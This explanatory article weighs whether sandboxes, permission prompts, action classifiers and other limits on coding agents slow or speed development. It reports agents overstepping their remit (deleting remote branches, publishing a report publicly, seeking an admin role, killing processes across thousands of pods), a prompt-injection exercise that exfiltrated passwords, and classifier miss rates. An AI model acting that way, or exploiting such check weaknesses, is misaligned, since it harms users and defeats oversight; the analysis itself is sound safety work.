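# Do Limits on Autonomous AI Agents Slow Development or Speed It Up?

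## What is limited, and how speed and failure are measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps, with little or no direction from a person at each one. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and calls outside services such as a cloud provider. The same access would let it delete a database or publish a password, so the companies that build agents and the teams that use them restrict what an agent can do. Developers disagree about how these restrictions affect their work. Some think they mostly slow it down. Others think firm limits let an agent work faster, because its mistakes stay small and nobody has to watch every step. Still others think some actions should wait for a check, and that the check is worth the delay.

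As AI agents have gained more access, the harm they could cause has grown. Anthropic develops the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

### The loop and the harness

*SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent instructions across different models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent receives a task, reasons about what to do, issues a tool call (such as reading a file or running a command), reads the result and reasons again, until the task is done. The model only proposes actions, and the software around it, called the harness, runs them and returns the results. Claude Code, for example, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

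de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for the term. There must be a loop, a set of tools, some management of what text the model has in front of it, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. On this definition an agent with no limits at all has no harness, so the practical choice is about which limits to use and how tight to make them. Even bypass mode, a setting in which an agent acts without permission prompts or any check that replaces them, is rarely pure. In Claude Code's version, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents, a command to delete the user's home directory still brings up a prompt.

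### Five kinds of limit

Limits on the environment restrict what an agent can reach, whatever it attempts. A sandbox, enforced from outside the model, restricts which files, processes and networks the agent can use. Egress control restricts where data can go from the agent's environment. These limits, together with the agent's passwords and keys, determine its blast radius, which is the most damage it could do with its access.

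Limits on single actions apply each time the agent proposes one. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before it runs. An action classifier is a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action, and a policy gate does the same with fixed rules in ordinary code. A well-known weakness of prompts is approval fatigue, where people pay less attention as they answer more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove inattention, but it does mean that careful refusals are rare.

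Limits on the workflow apply to the whole run. A team can make the agent follow fixed steps in a fixed order, or cap its steps, running time or spending. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, describes such caps as part of what makes an agent reliable, since without them it can loop indefinitely or run up costs.

Organisational limits involve other people. A colleague reviews a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, before anyone merges it. In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of users first, then to more users if nothing breaks.

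Written instructions differ from the other limits because nothing enforces them. Claude Code loads a project's instruction file at the start of every session, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration". An instruction such as "never push directly to main" makes the agent less likely to do so, but the agent still can.

### One task under each limit

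Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, that shows how these limits differ. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history. Local branches are on a developer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

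The agent was trying to help and went further than the request allowed. Nobody had attacked it, and there was no prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, or slips them into its task, to make it serve the attacker's goals.

Whether a sandbox would have stopped the deletion depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's local sandbox lets commands contact only approved internet domains and asks the user about new ones. A developer whose agent regularly sends code to GitHub, a widely used code host, will already have approved github.com. The sandbox checks the destination's name but does not inspect the encrypted traffic, so a deletion would pass as easily as any other update. A narrower control would have worked, such as the proxy between the agent and GitHub in Anthropic's hosted cloud sessions, which rejects every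 branch deletion. Both controls add little running delay (Anthropic calls the local sandbox's overhead minimal), though someone has to configure the boundary and some tools will not run inside it. The proxy also rejects deletions the user wants, which the user then has to do by hand.

A permission prompt would have shown the user the command, and the user could have refused it. The delay lasts until the user answers, which could take a few seconds if they are at the keyboard or a whole night if the agent is running unattended. Anthropic lets teams keep such a prompt for every push to the server even when a classifier handles everything else. That includes deleting a remote branch, which git, the version-control program, treats as a kind of push.

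The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode targets this case. Its default rules, which Willison (2026) published on launch day in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, include "deleting remote branches" in the list of actions to block. The check adds a round trip to a second model before most shell commands and network operations, and some dangerous actions still get past it. A policy gate that denies the deletion command adds almost no delay and does not depend on any model's judgement. However, it can miss some deletions because it matches the command as written, and git offers more than one way to write a remote deletion.

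Among workflow limits, a step cap would not have prevented the damage, because the agent needed only about three actions to do it. A fixed sequence (list the branches, show the list, wait for a yes, then delete) would have exposed the misunderstanding and added only one pause per task. People may make better use of such a pause than of single prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans put to them and 3% of individual permission requests, though plans may simply be wrong more often than commands are.

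Organisational limits would mostly not have applied in this case. Deleting a branch creates no pull request for a colleague to read and ships nothing to customers, so it triggers neither review nor a staged release. These limits can add hours or days to an ordinary change, but they would not have delayed this task. A team can set rules on its code host that forbid deleting particular branches, but it probably would not have thought to protect old, half-forgotten ones.

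Writing "never delete remote branches" in the project's instruction file would have taken no time and might well have worked. If the user gives that order in conversation, auto mode's classifier also receives it and blocks matching actions. But Anthropic warns that the order can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation to save space, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

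So the slowest limits on this list would have given the least protection, while a narrow ban on one operation would have given a good deal with almost no delay. The order could easily reverse for another failure, such as a subtle bug in the code, which review might catch but a sandbox might let through. It makes little sense to ask whether limits are slow or safe without naming the limit and the failure.

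### The measures

Arguments about speed and safety draw on several different quantities, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to release | Elapsed time from the start of work on a change until users have it | How many changes are under way at once |
| Throughput | Finished work, such as merged changes or releases, in a given period | Whether the work holds up afterwards |
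| Task completion rate (security papers call it utility) | Share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes | How long they took and how much help the agent needed |
| False denial rate | Share of legitimate actions that a limit blocks | Whether the agent found another way |
| Miss rate | Share of dangerous actions that a check lets through | How often dangerous actions come up at all |
| Change failure rate | Share of released changes that cause a fault needing repair or reversal | Harm outside a release, such as the deleted branches |
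| Severity of harm | How bad a failure is, and whether anyone can undo it | How often it happens |

Reducing false denials usually increases misses, and vice versa. Auto mode's classifier has a fast stage, which Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, and a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the fast one flags. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage cut false denials to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, on a set of only 52 real cases. A false denial doesn't necessarily make the task fail, because Anthropic's harness returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another route after one retry. A limit can therefore add to the working time without changing the completion rate.

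Anthropic has rated severity on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The score for the branch deletion would depend on whether another copy exists. If a colleague still has one, anyone can restore the branch in a minute, but if the server held the only copy of a month's unmerged work, that work is lost.

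### Faster coding, fewer failures

Suppose a change takes two days to write, waits three days for review, and needs one day for testing and release. An agent that halves the writing time cuts the total from six days to five, so users get the change 17% sooner.

Faster coding can even lengthen the wait for release. Suppose an AI agent raises a team's output from ten changes a week to twenty, but the team's reviewers can still handle only ten. The team still releases ten changes a week, and the review queue grows by ten. After four weeks, forty changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait four weeks for review. A limit that slowed the agent's coding by a tenth would not delay any of this team's releases, because eighteen changes a week is still more than the reviewers can handle.

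Figures from one stage of the work therefore need careful interpretation. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and users chose the mode themselves, so the busier ones may have been the first to switch. The figure also measures throughput, not how much sooner finished software was delivered.

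Failure counts can also mislead, because total damage depends on both the number of failures and the size of each. For example, an agent confined to one project folder might make twenty mistakes a year, each taking an hour to repair, for a total of 20 hours. The team then moves to a better model and gives it access to the production database. The new agent makes only five mistakes a year. Four take an hour each to repair, but the fifth wipes customer records and takes 200 hours. The number of failures has fallen by three quarters, but total repair time has grown about tenfold, to 204 hours. Anthropic says of its own position that better training and safeguards keep lowering the chance of a failure, while every extension of capability and access increases the blast radius, meaning the damage a failure could do.

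### Compared with what, for which work, over what period

The same limit can look like a gain or a loss depending on the baseline. Anthropic concedes that its classifier, with a 17% miss rate, is a large improvement for someone who was using bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for someone who was reading every command carefully. The typical user, who approves nearly everything, falls somewhere in between. A limit can also let a team give an agent work it would not otherwise have delegated, in which case the right comparison is with a person doing that work by hand.

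The rest of the harness has to stay the same across the comparison. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 1 of 50 programming tasks (2%) in one harness and 6 (12%) in another. The ratio is unreliable with counts this small, but a gap like this could easily hide the effect of a sandbox or a prompt.

The kind of work matters because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. People can reverse a bad file edit in seconds with version control, but they cannot make a published password secret again. The measurement period matters because a limit adds set-up and waiting time immediately, while the failures it prevents are rare. If an agent causes one serious failure in every thousand tasks, a trial of a hundred tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing none, in which case it would measure the delay but not the benefit.

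The question has two parts. The first is whether adding a particular limit, with the same model, harness and tasks, raises or lowers the amount of finished work a team releases over a stated period, after subtracting the time it spends on repairs. The second is how much severe harm the limit prevents, meaning harm that can't be measured in repair time.

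## The view that limits mostly slow agents down

Some of the best-known writers on coding agents run them in bypass mode because they think permission prompts do far more harm than they prevent. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had tried it or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. The setting's official name is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but engineers mostly call it YOLO mode, for "you only live once".

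### Engineers who turn the prompts off

In June 2025, the open-source programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, "I disable all permission checks." He gives an agent a job with effectively full permissions, waits for it to finish and rarely interrupts. In a talk that Willison summarised in *Agentic Coding*, Ronacher said that working this way greatly increases productivity.

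In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) describes a coding agent as a brute-force tool that, given a clear goal, tries one thing after another until something works. An agent looking for the best way to speed up a database query might try thirty options, and under the default settings it could ask for approval each time. Willison finds this tedious, but his main complaint is that it makes the agent much worse at the kind of search it does best. He calls bypass mode, which skips these requests, "so dangerous" but also "key to getting the most productive results". In a talk, he told the audience never to use it, yet said it feels like "a completely different product" because the user can leave the agent with a hard problem and do something else.

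Mario Zechner went further and left the choice out of his own coding agent, pi, which has no permission prompts, no check on commands and no cap on steps. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, calls the security measures in other agents "mostly security theater". He argues that an agent that can read private files, run code and reach the network can always find a way to send data out. Cutting off the network would prevent that but make the agent "mostly useless", and he thinks an agent can get around a list of approved domains.

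This is a good argument against trusting a sandbox to stop a determined thief, but a weaker one against limits in general. Nobody was trying to steal anything when the agent deleted those remote branches, and a control that an attacker could evade will usually still stop an agent that is not trying to evade it. Zechner also tested pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and concluded that a minimal harness can do as well as an elaborate one. But agents normally run such benchmarks with nobody there to answer approval requests, so the result has little bearing on how much approvals slow agents down.

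Jim Fisher, a founding engineer at the software company Granola, argues that bypass mode is safer. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, he describes approving a script, then a fix to the script, then another run, until he approves without really reading. By then he is in bypass mode anyway, "except I have to sit at the keyboard to skip the permissions". Companies give a new employee accounts with limited rights and let the services behind those accounts enforce the limits, instead of having someone approve every script the employee runs. Fisher wants the same for agents and says bypass mode forces the user to set up those limits.

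That last step is doubtful, because the setting doesn't check which passwords are on the machine. Willison lists three ways to run in bypass mode: use a sandbox, use someone else's computer, or take the risk. He says most people take the risk.

These engineers mainly reject the permission prompt. Ronacher and Willison suggest running the agent in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Zechner suggests a container for anyone uneasy about full access, and Fisher relies on restricted credentials. All four describe their own experience, and none reports timing the same work with and without prompts.

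### The waiting argument

The complaint about prompts has a simple mathematical form. Suppose human approval takes up a share s of the time from the start of a task to its end, and the agent works for the rest. If a new model makes the agent k times faster, while people answer no faster than before, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however large k becomes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law when they apply it to programs that only partly benefit from extra processors.

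If waiting for people takes up 20% of a task (s = 20%), faster agents can speed it up at most fivefold. A ten-hour task with two hours of waiting would take six hours with an agent twice as fast, 2.8 hours with one ten times as fast, and two hours even with an instantaneous agent. Waiting makes up 71% of the 2.8 hours, so people account for a larger share of the time as agents improve. In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, the blogger simplythought keeps asking, "Why am I the limiting factor here?" The blogger stopped writing code after one model release in September 2025, stopped reviewing it after another that November, and turned to bypass mode after a third in early 2026.

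Waits are longest when nobody is at the keyboard. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it conceded that under its default approvals "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Suppose a developer starts a four-hour task at 6 p.m. and goes home, and the agent needs an approval at 6.30. The developer answers at 9 the next morning, and the agent finishes at 12.30. Waiting took 14.5 of the 18.5 hours, so s is 78%, and no improvement in the model could make this task even 1.3 times faster.

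The formula is correct, but the fivefold figure is easy to misread. It is the most that faster agents could achieve while approvals stay as they are. If a team with s at 20% dropped approvals today, a ten-hour task would take eight hours, a speed-up of 1.25.

The formula also describes only a single task. Peter Steinberger, a developer working alone on an application of about 300,000 lines, writes in *just talk to it* that he runs three to eight agents at once. Someone who works this way can answer one agent's prompt while the others keep working, so adding agents can raise throughput until the prompts take all of that person's attention.

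The argument also doesn't apply to limits that work without a person. A sandbox, a policy gate and an action classifier all run at machine speed and add nothing to s unless they refer a decision to someone. Bypass mode does not remove a colleague's review of the finished code, so it will hardly speed up a team that spends most of its waiting time on that review. A team can also keep approval and lower s by requiring it once per task instead of once per command.

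### The upkeep of sandboxes

Replacing prompts with a sandbox removes most of the waiting but creates other work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. If an agent has to install a package from an unfamiliar site, run tests against a local database and open the application in a browser, each step may fail until somebody works out what the sandbox blocked and decides whether to allow it.

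Steinberger found that separating agents can slow work down. He tried giving each agent its own copy of the project so that agents would not interfere with each other's changes. But each copy would need its own running server, and he can register only some web addresses for logging in through Twitter. A sandbox causes similar trouble, although separate copies are not a sandbox. He went back to running most of his agents in one folder because it "gets stuff done the fastest". He also found hosted agents, which run on a vendor's machines, annoying to set up, though he kept using one of them.

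This setup work does slow developers down, but only when they start a project or add a service, whereas prompts interrupt nearly every action. Suppose a sandbox takes three hours to set up and ten minutes to adjust for each new service. That would be a heavy burden for a freelancer who starts a new project every week, but a team of thirty that shares one configuration for a year would barely notice it. Some developers can also hand the work to a vendor. Willison's favourite option is GitHub Codespaces, which supplies a ready-made container on Microsoft's machines. The worst outcomes he sees there are that an attacker steals the code or that bad code reaches the attached repository.

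The upkeep argument hardly applies to narrower limits. A rule that denies one command or a spending cap on one account takes minutes to set up and probably won't need changing for months.

### Structure that stronger models outgrow

Even a limit that hardly slows agents today might become a hindrance as models improve. This argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective, "by a large margin". He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems because it helps in the short term, but as computing gets cheaper, general methods that use more of it soon do better.

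Several developers now apply this lesson to harnesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle. Anthropic added resets to the harness to correct this, but the assumption behind them no longer held when it ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5. Schmid's *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* lists similar cases. Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, rebuilt its harness five times in six months. Vercel, a web-hosting company, removed 80% of its agent's tools and got faster responses in fewer steps.

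Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, estimates that extra structure extends a model's capability by perhaps 10–20%, as ayushjj reports in *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*. Cherny says the alternative is to wait for the next model. In *the bitter lesson for harness builders*, the blogger dyb, who is dismantling a personal harness, complains of ending up "working for the harness, not the other way around".

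Some versions of the argument explicitly include limits. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts guardrails as part of the harness and says that designing a harness partly means deciding "what you can take out". leehanchung's *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that newer models will absorb almost all harness code, and puts lists of permitted tools in the same category as retry rules and planning loops.

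Those lists do not belong there. A reset helps a model do something it could not manage alone, so it becomes useless once the model can. A ban on deleting remote branches does not make up for a lack of skill, and a stronger model may still misjudge which branches the user meant. Sutton was writing about which methods perform best, not about what a system should have permission to touch, and none of Schmid's examples involves a company removing a sandbox.

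OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the best-known coding agents, seem to draw the same distinction. A speaker from OpenAI's Codex team told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that the harness and the model evolve together, but called the default restrictions on files and network "really important". Anthropic built its hosted agent service so that engineers can replace the harness without replacing the sandbox, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Engineering — Scaling Managed Agents* (2026).

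The obsolescence argument does hold for limits based on a guess about a model's competence. A cap of thirty steps may suit a model that loses track of its task after thirty, but it will stop a better model early in a two-hundred-step task. Fixed workflows carry a similar risk. Raykar (2025) advises building whatever structure of this kind the current model needs and making it easy to remove.

In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani recommends adding a constraint only after a real failure and removing it only when a capable model has made it redundant. It is hard to tell when a constraint has become redundant, because a month without failures could mean that the model has improved or that the constraint is working. A log of blocked actions helps a little. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, have included a classifier denial since mid-May. This shows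 that the classifier is blocking actions, but not how many of the denials prevented harm and how many were mistaken.

### Attacks on agents in bypass mode

The best evidence that newer models need fewer limits comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, in July 2026. The evaluators used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In each, an attacker tried to steal sensitive data, commit fraud or obtain passwords. They ran every scenario ten times, making 720 attempts per model in each mode. They had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model.

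In bypass mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the three models Anthropic names (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. None succeeded in auto mode. The same attacks worked 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review on. The attacks were evidently not weak, and the Claude models resisted them better without any check than Sol did with one. OpenAI updated its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so its results may have changed.

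A real attacker would tune attacks to the model in use, which could raise the success rate considerably. The 720 attempts were also ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so they are less informative than 720 different attacks would be. Even at a success rate of 0.09% per attempt, an agent that faced a thousand such attacks would have about a 60% chance of falling for at least one.

The larger gap is that the test covers only injected attacks. A model that resists nearly every planted instruction can still do something dangerous for one of the three other reasons Anthropic lists: it takes more initiative than the user wanted, misunderstands what it is working with, or pursues a goal of its own.

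In one example from Anthropic's internal use, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after its upload to an internal drive failed. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. A third tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode stopped all three, and Anthropic does not attribute any of them to an attacker. The Trajectory Labs result therefore supports relaxing checks meant mainly to catch injections, at least for these models, but not giving an agent administrative rights it does not need.

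### Losing ground to rivals

A company might accept that a limit is worthwhile and still fear that rivals without one will overtake it. Business leaders raised this objection in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its gains in AI capability. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* reports that Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at the finance company Credibly, said pulling back would give an advantage to whoever kept going. Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California told the same outlet that slowing a few leading firms "will not stop progress globally".

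For a team using agents, the argument holds only if the limit reduces the amount of work finished, and timing can make that hard to judge. Suppose a limit reduces a company's output by 5% and prevents one failure every two years that would destroy eight weeks of work. Over two years, the company loses about five weeks of work to the limit but avoids losing eight, a net gain of about three weeks. But a rival without the limit is ahead every week until its failure arrives, and may look better run for most of that time. Competition can therefore push companies to drop limits that are worth having, especially if customers or outsiders would bear much of the damage. A rule that binds every competitor would relieve this pressure, though Kejriwal's point about global progress suggests how hard such a rule would be to apply.

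Someone can also oppose slowing model development and still support limits on agents. Kejriwal thinks that once a system can start workflows on its own, permissions and human approval become the real safety work. Jiang worries that AI has no idea of what is acceptable, "only what is technically feasible". The competition argument is weakest against limits that take almost no time, such as narrow credentials or a ban on one command, because a rival gains almost nothing by skipping them.

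## The view that a firm boundary lets agents work faster

Most of the engineers who turn off permission prompts still suggest putting the agent in a container or limiting which passwords it has. Others base their case on that boundary. They argue that if the environment caps the damage an agent can do, nobody needs to approve each step, so the agent can run unattended, for longer, and alongside other agents. Anthropic's engineers write, "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

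### Who holds this view

Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, both sell agents and earn more when customers leave agents running longer. Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's sandboxed agents work freely inside the boundary and ask for approval only when they need to step outside it, most often to reach the internet.

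Simon Willison does not sell agents, but Fly, which sells sandboxes, sponsors some of his work (Willison, 2026, *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*). *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes three side projects that he finished in 48 hours by leaving Claude Code alone. For one of them, he told the agent to get a new text-recognition model running in a fresh container on a small Nvidia computer. It took 40 minutes and three more prompts, and he had breakfast and worked on other projects in the meantime. He advises developers to "live dangerously", but in a sandbox. The software engineer McQuaid (2026) also finds agents far more productive at some tasks in bypass mode and calls a good sandbox essential for it. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends sandboxing as "a sensible default" in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026).

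The payments company Stripe uses coding agents heavily but doesn't sell them. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that run unattended with full permissions and no confirmation prompts, each on its own cloud machine, so a mistake can damage only that machine. Every week Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests written entirely by these agents and reviewed by people. An engineer might have half a dozen machines running at once. Steinberger gave up on separate copies of his project partly because each would have needed its own server, but Stripe's machines come with the code and services already loaded. Stripe's figures show that the arrangement works at scale, but not how much time it saves, because Stripe does not report how much its engineers would have finished with prompts switched on.

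Supporters prefer a firm boundary to relying on the model's judgement because the model may have no reason to refuse a harmful request. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing an instruction to send out cloud passwords. Claude complied in 24 of Anthropic's 25 runs of the prompt. Because the request came from the user, neither the model nor a classifier had anything unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have protected the passwords.

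### The operating-system sandbox

To open a file or use the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's core, the kernel. An operating-system sandbox attaches rules to a program before it starts, and the kernel checks the program's requests against them. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the rules also cover any programs that a command starts. They apply to what a command does, however the agent words it. For this reason, Willison prefers sandboxes to lists of approved command patterns, which he considers inherently unreliable.

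Each operating system needs its own version:

- **macOS.** Claude Code and Cursor both use Seatbelt, an Apple feature that takes a written profile of what a program may read, write and contact. Apple introduced it in 2007 and has discouraged its use since 2016, but important programs such as the Chrome browser still rely on it.
- **Linux.** Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the computer's files. Cursor combines two kernel features: seccomp, which blocks unsafe system calls, and Landlock, which restricts access to files.
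- **Windows.** Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files across the machine but write only inside the workspace (the project folder), and it denies direct network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how all traffic goes to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an approved list and asks the user about new ones. OpenAI's Codex has similar defaults, starting with the network off and typically limiting the agent to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that, for its own staff, the company allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

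Suppose an agent runs a project's tests in Claude Code's sandbox. The kernel lets the tests write a report to the project folder but blocks them from changing a settings file elsewhere on the machine. When the tests request a package from an unfamiliar website, the proxy holds the request and the user sees a prompt. The rest of the run needs no approval.

The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could easily break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Willison considers the file limits easy to build and the network limits "really hard". Some files inside the project need protection too. Cursor blocks writes to git hooks, scripts that git runs automatically. If an agent could edit a hook, the code it added might run outside the sandbox the next time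 the developer used git.

Error messages also need to make the boundary clear to the agent. When Cursor tested agents in its sandbox, they often retried blocked commands without asking for wider permission. Cursor changed the harness so that the error message named the restriction and sometimes suggested asking for approval. The agents then recovered much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly. Poor error messages therefore cause some of the delay agents face in a sandbox, and developers can fix them without loosening the boundary.

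Claude Code's built-in sandbox supports only part of the speed claim. It covers shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside services run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic recommends the sandbox to people who want fewer prompts during everyday work, but says it is not enough by itself for fully unattended runs. For bypass mode, Anthropic tells users to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. The sandbox runtime is a separate package that applies the same kind of restrictions to everything Claude Code does.

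### The disposable server container

A container gives a group of programs their own files and network settings, although they share the host computer's kernel. A disposable container lasts for one session and is then deleted. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in such a container on Anthropic's servers. A layer called gVisor handles most of the container's system calls, so the code has little direct contact with the host's kernel. Nothing runs on the user's computer, and the agent can do only minimal damage. But Anthropic concedes that this also limits what the agent can achieve, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot work on the user's local files.

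Containers take time to start, though good engineering can avoid much of the delay. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally ran the harness inside the container, so every session had to wait for its container to start and copy the project, even if the agent never ran any code. Anthropic moved the harness out and now creates a container only when the agent needs one. The median wait for the first word of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Sessions can also now continue after a container crash, which used to end them, because the harness reports an error to the model and the model can request a new container.

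Other companies prepare machines in advance. Stripe uses whole cloud machines instead of containers but treats them as equally replaceable. It keeps a pool of them with code, tools and services already loaded, and aims to have one ready within ten seconds. Husain (2026), in *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments*, reports that the finance company Ramp rebuilds its standard machine every 30 minutes, so an agent can take a copy, fetch the latest changes and start work in under a second. Husain was summarising a talk by Adam Azzam of Modal, which sells sandboxes. These times all come from companies that build or sell the systems.

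Hosted designs can also keep passwords out of the agent's reach. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the sandbox holds only a limited credential. The proxy that rejects branch deletions also holds the real access token, and attaches it only after checking that the agent's changes are going to the right branch. Willison praises a similar feature in Deno Sandbox, a hosted product. The agent's code receives only a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key when a request goes to an approved service. Willison later worked with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, on sandboxes that offer the same protection to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

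### The local virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs on the user's desktop. Most Cowork users could not judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that never required them to.

The user chooses a folder for the agent to work in. Cowork makes that folder and Claude's settings available to a virtual machine, and code running inside it cannot access the rest of the computer. The user's passwords stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives only a limited token for that session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's other access. Cowork can also make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. A misbehaving agent could still ruin the files it can edit, and connecting it to outside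 services would give it access to more.

### Start-up cost, demands on the user and blast radius

Anthropic compares its three products on these points, and the table fills in some practical detail.

| Design | Start-up cost | Demands on the user | What a failing agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Very low | Judging requests to go outside the boundary, which requires understanding shell commands | The project folder, and anything it can change through approved destinations |
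| Disposable server container (claude.ai) | Starting a container | None while the agent works | Temporary files inside the container |
| Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Starting a whole virtual machine | Choosing which folders to share | The shared folders, and any services the user connects |

On the Mac, Cursor rejected virtual machines because they would take too long to start and use too much memory, and containers because they run only Linux programs. Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of a virtual machine for Cowork, whose users need more protection than developers do. Anthropic advises matching the strength of the isolation to how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

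An agent will not always finish soonest under the design that starts fastest. A developer who watches an agent for two minutes will prefer the operating-system sandbox, because it starts quickly and the developer can easily answer a prompt. For a six-hour overnight job, even a minute of start-up time is trivial, and whether the agent will stop to ask for approval matters far more.

### How much time a boundary could save

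A simple formula captures the argument about time:

expected total time = work + waiting + (chance of damage × recovery time)

Permission prompts are meant to lower the chance of damage, but they make the agent wait for approval. Bypass mode removes the wait but doesn't change the chance of damage or the time needed to recover from it. A sandbox reduces both the wait and the recovery time.

Anthropic found that a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% when its own staff used it. The following example uses that figure, but its other numbers are invented. An agent needs 20 minutes to do a task. Without a sandbox, it asks for approval 50 times, and each answer takes half a minute, which adds 25 minutes of waiting. With a sandbox, it asks 8 times, which adds 4 minutes. If the agent does serious damage, recovery takes two working days without a sandbox. With one, it takes 10 minutes, because the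 developer only has to restore the project folder.

If p is the chance of damage per task, bypass mode takes 20 + 960p minutes on average and the sandbox takes 24 + 10p. The sandbox is faster when 950p is greater than 4, which means p is above about 0.42%, or roughly one task in 240.

| Chance of damage per task | Bypass mode | Sandbox | Prompts that catch every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21.0 minutes | 24.0 minutes | 45 minutes |
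| 1% | 29.6 minutes | 24.1 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 5% | 68.0 minutes | 24.5 minutes | 45 minutes |

With these numbers, the sandbox is faster than prompts whatever the chance of damage, even if the person answering the prompts never makes a mistake. The example also helps explain why so many developers choose bypass mode. With the same numbers, bypass mode is faster than prompts unless the prompts prevent damage in more than 2.6% of tasks.

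The 0.42% threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often, a smaller cut than Anthropic's. If the sandbox in the example removed only 40% of the prompts, 30 would remain, and the threshold would rise to about 1.6%. Recovery time matters even more. A developer with good backups and no important passwords on the machine might need only an hour to recover without a sandbox. Then, even with the 84% cut, the sandbox saves time only if the agent does damage in more than 8% of tasks.

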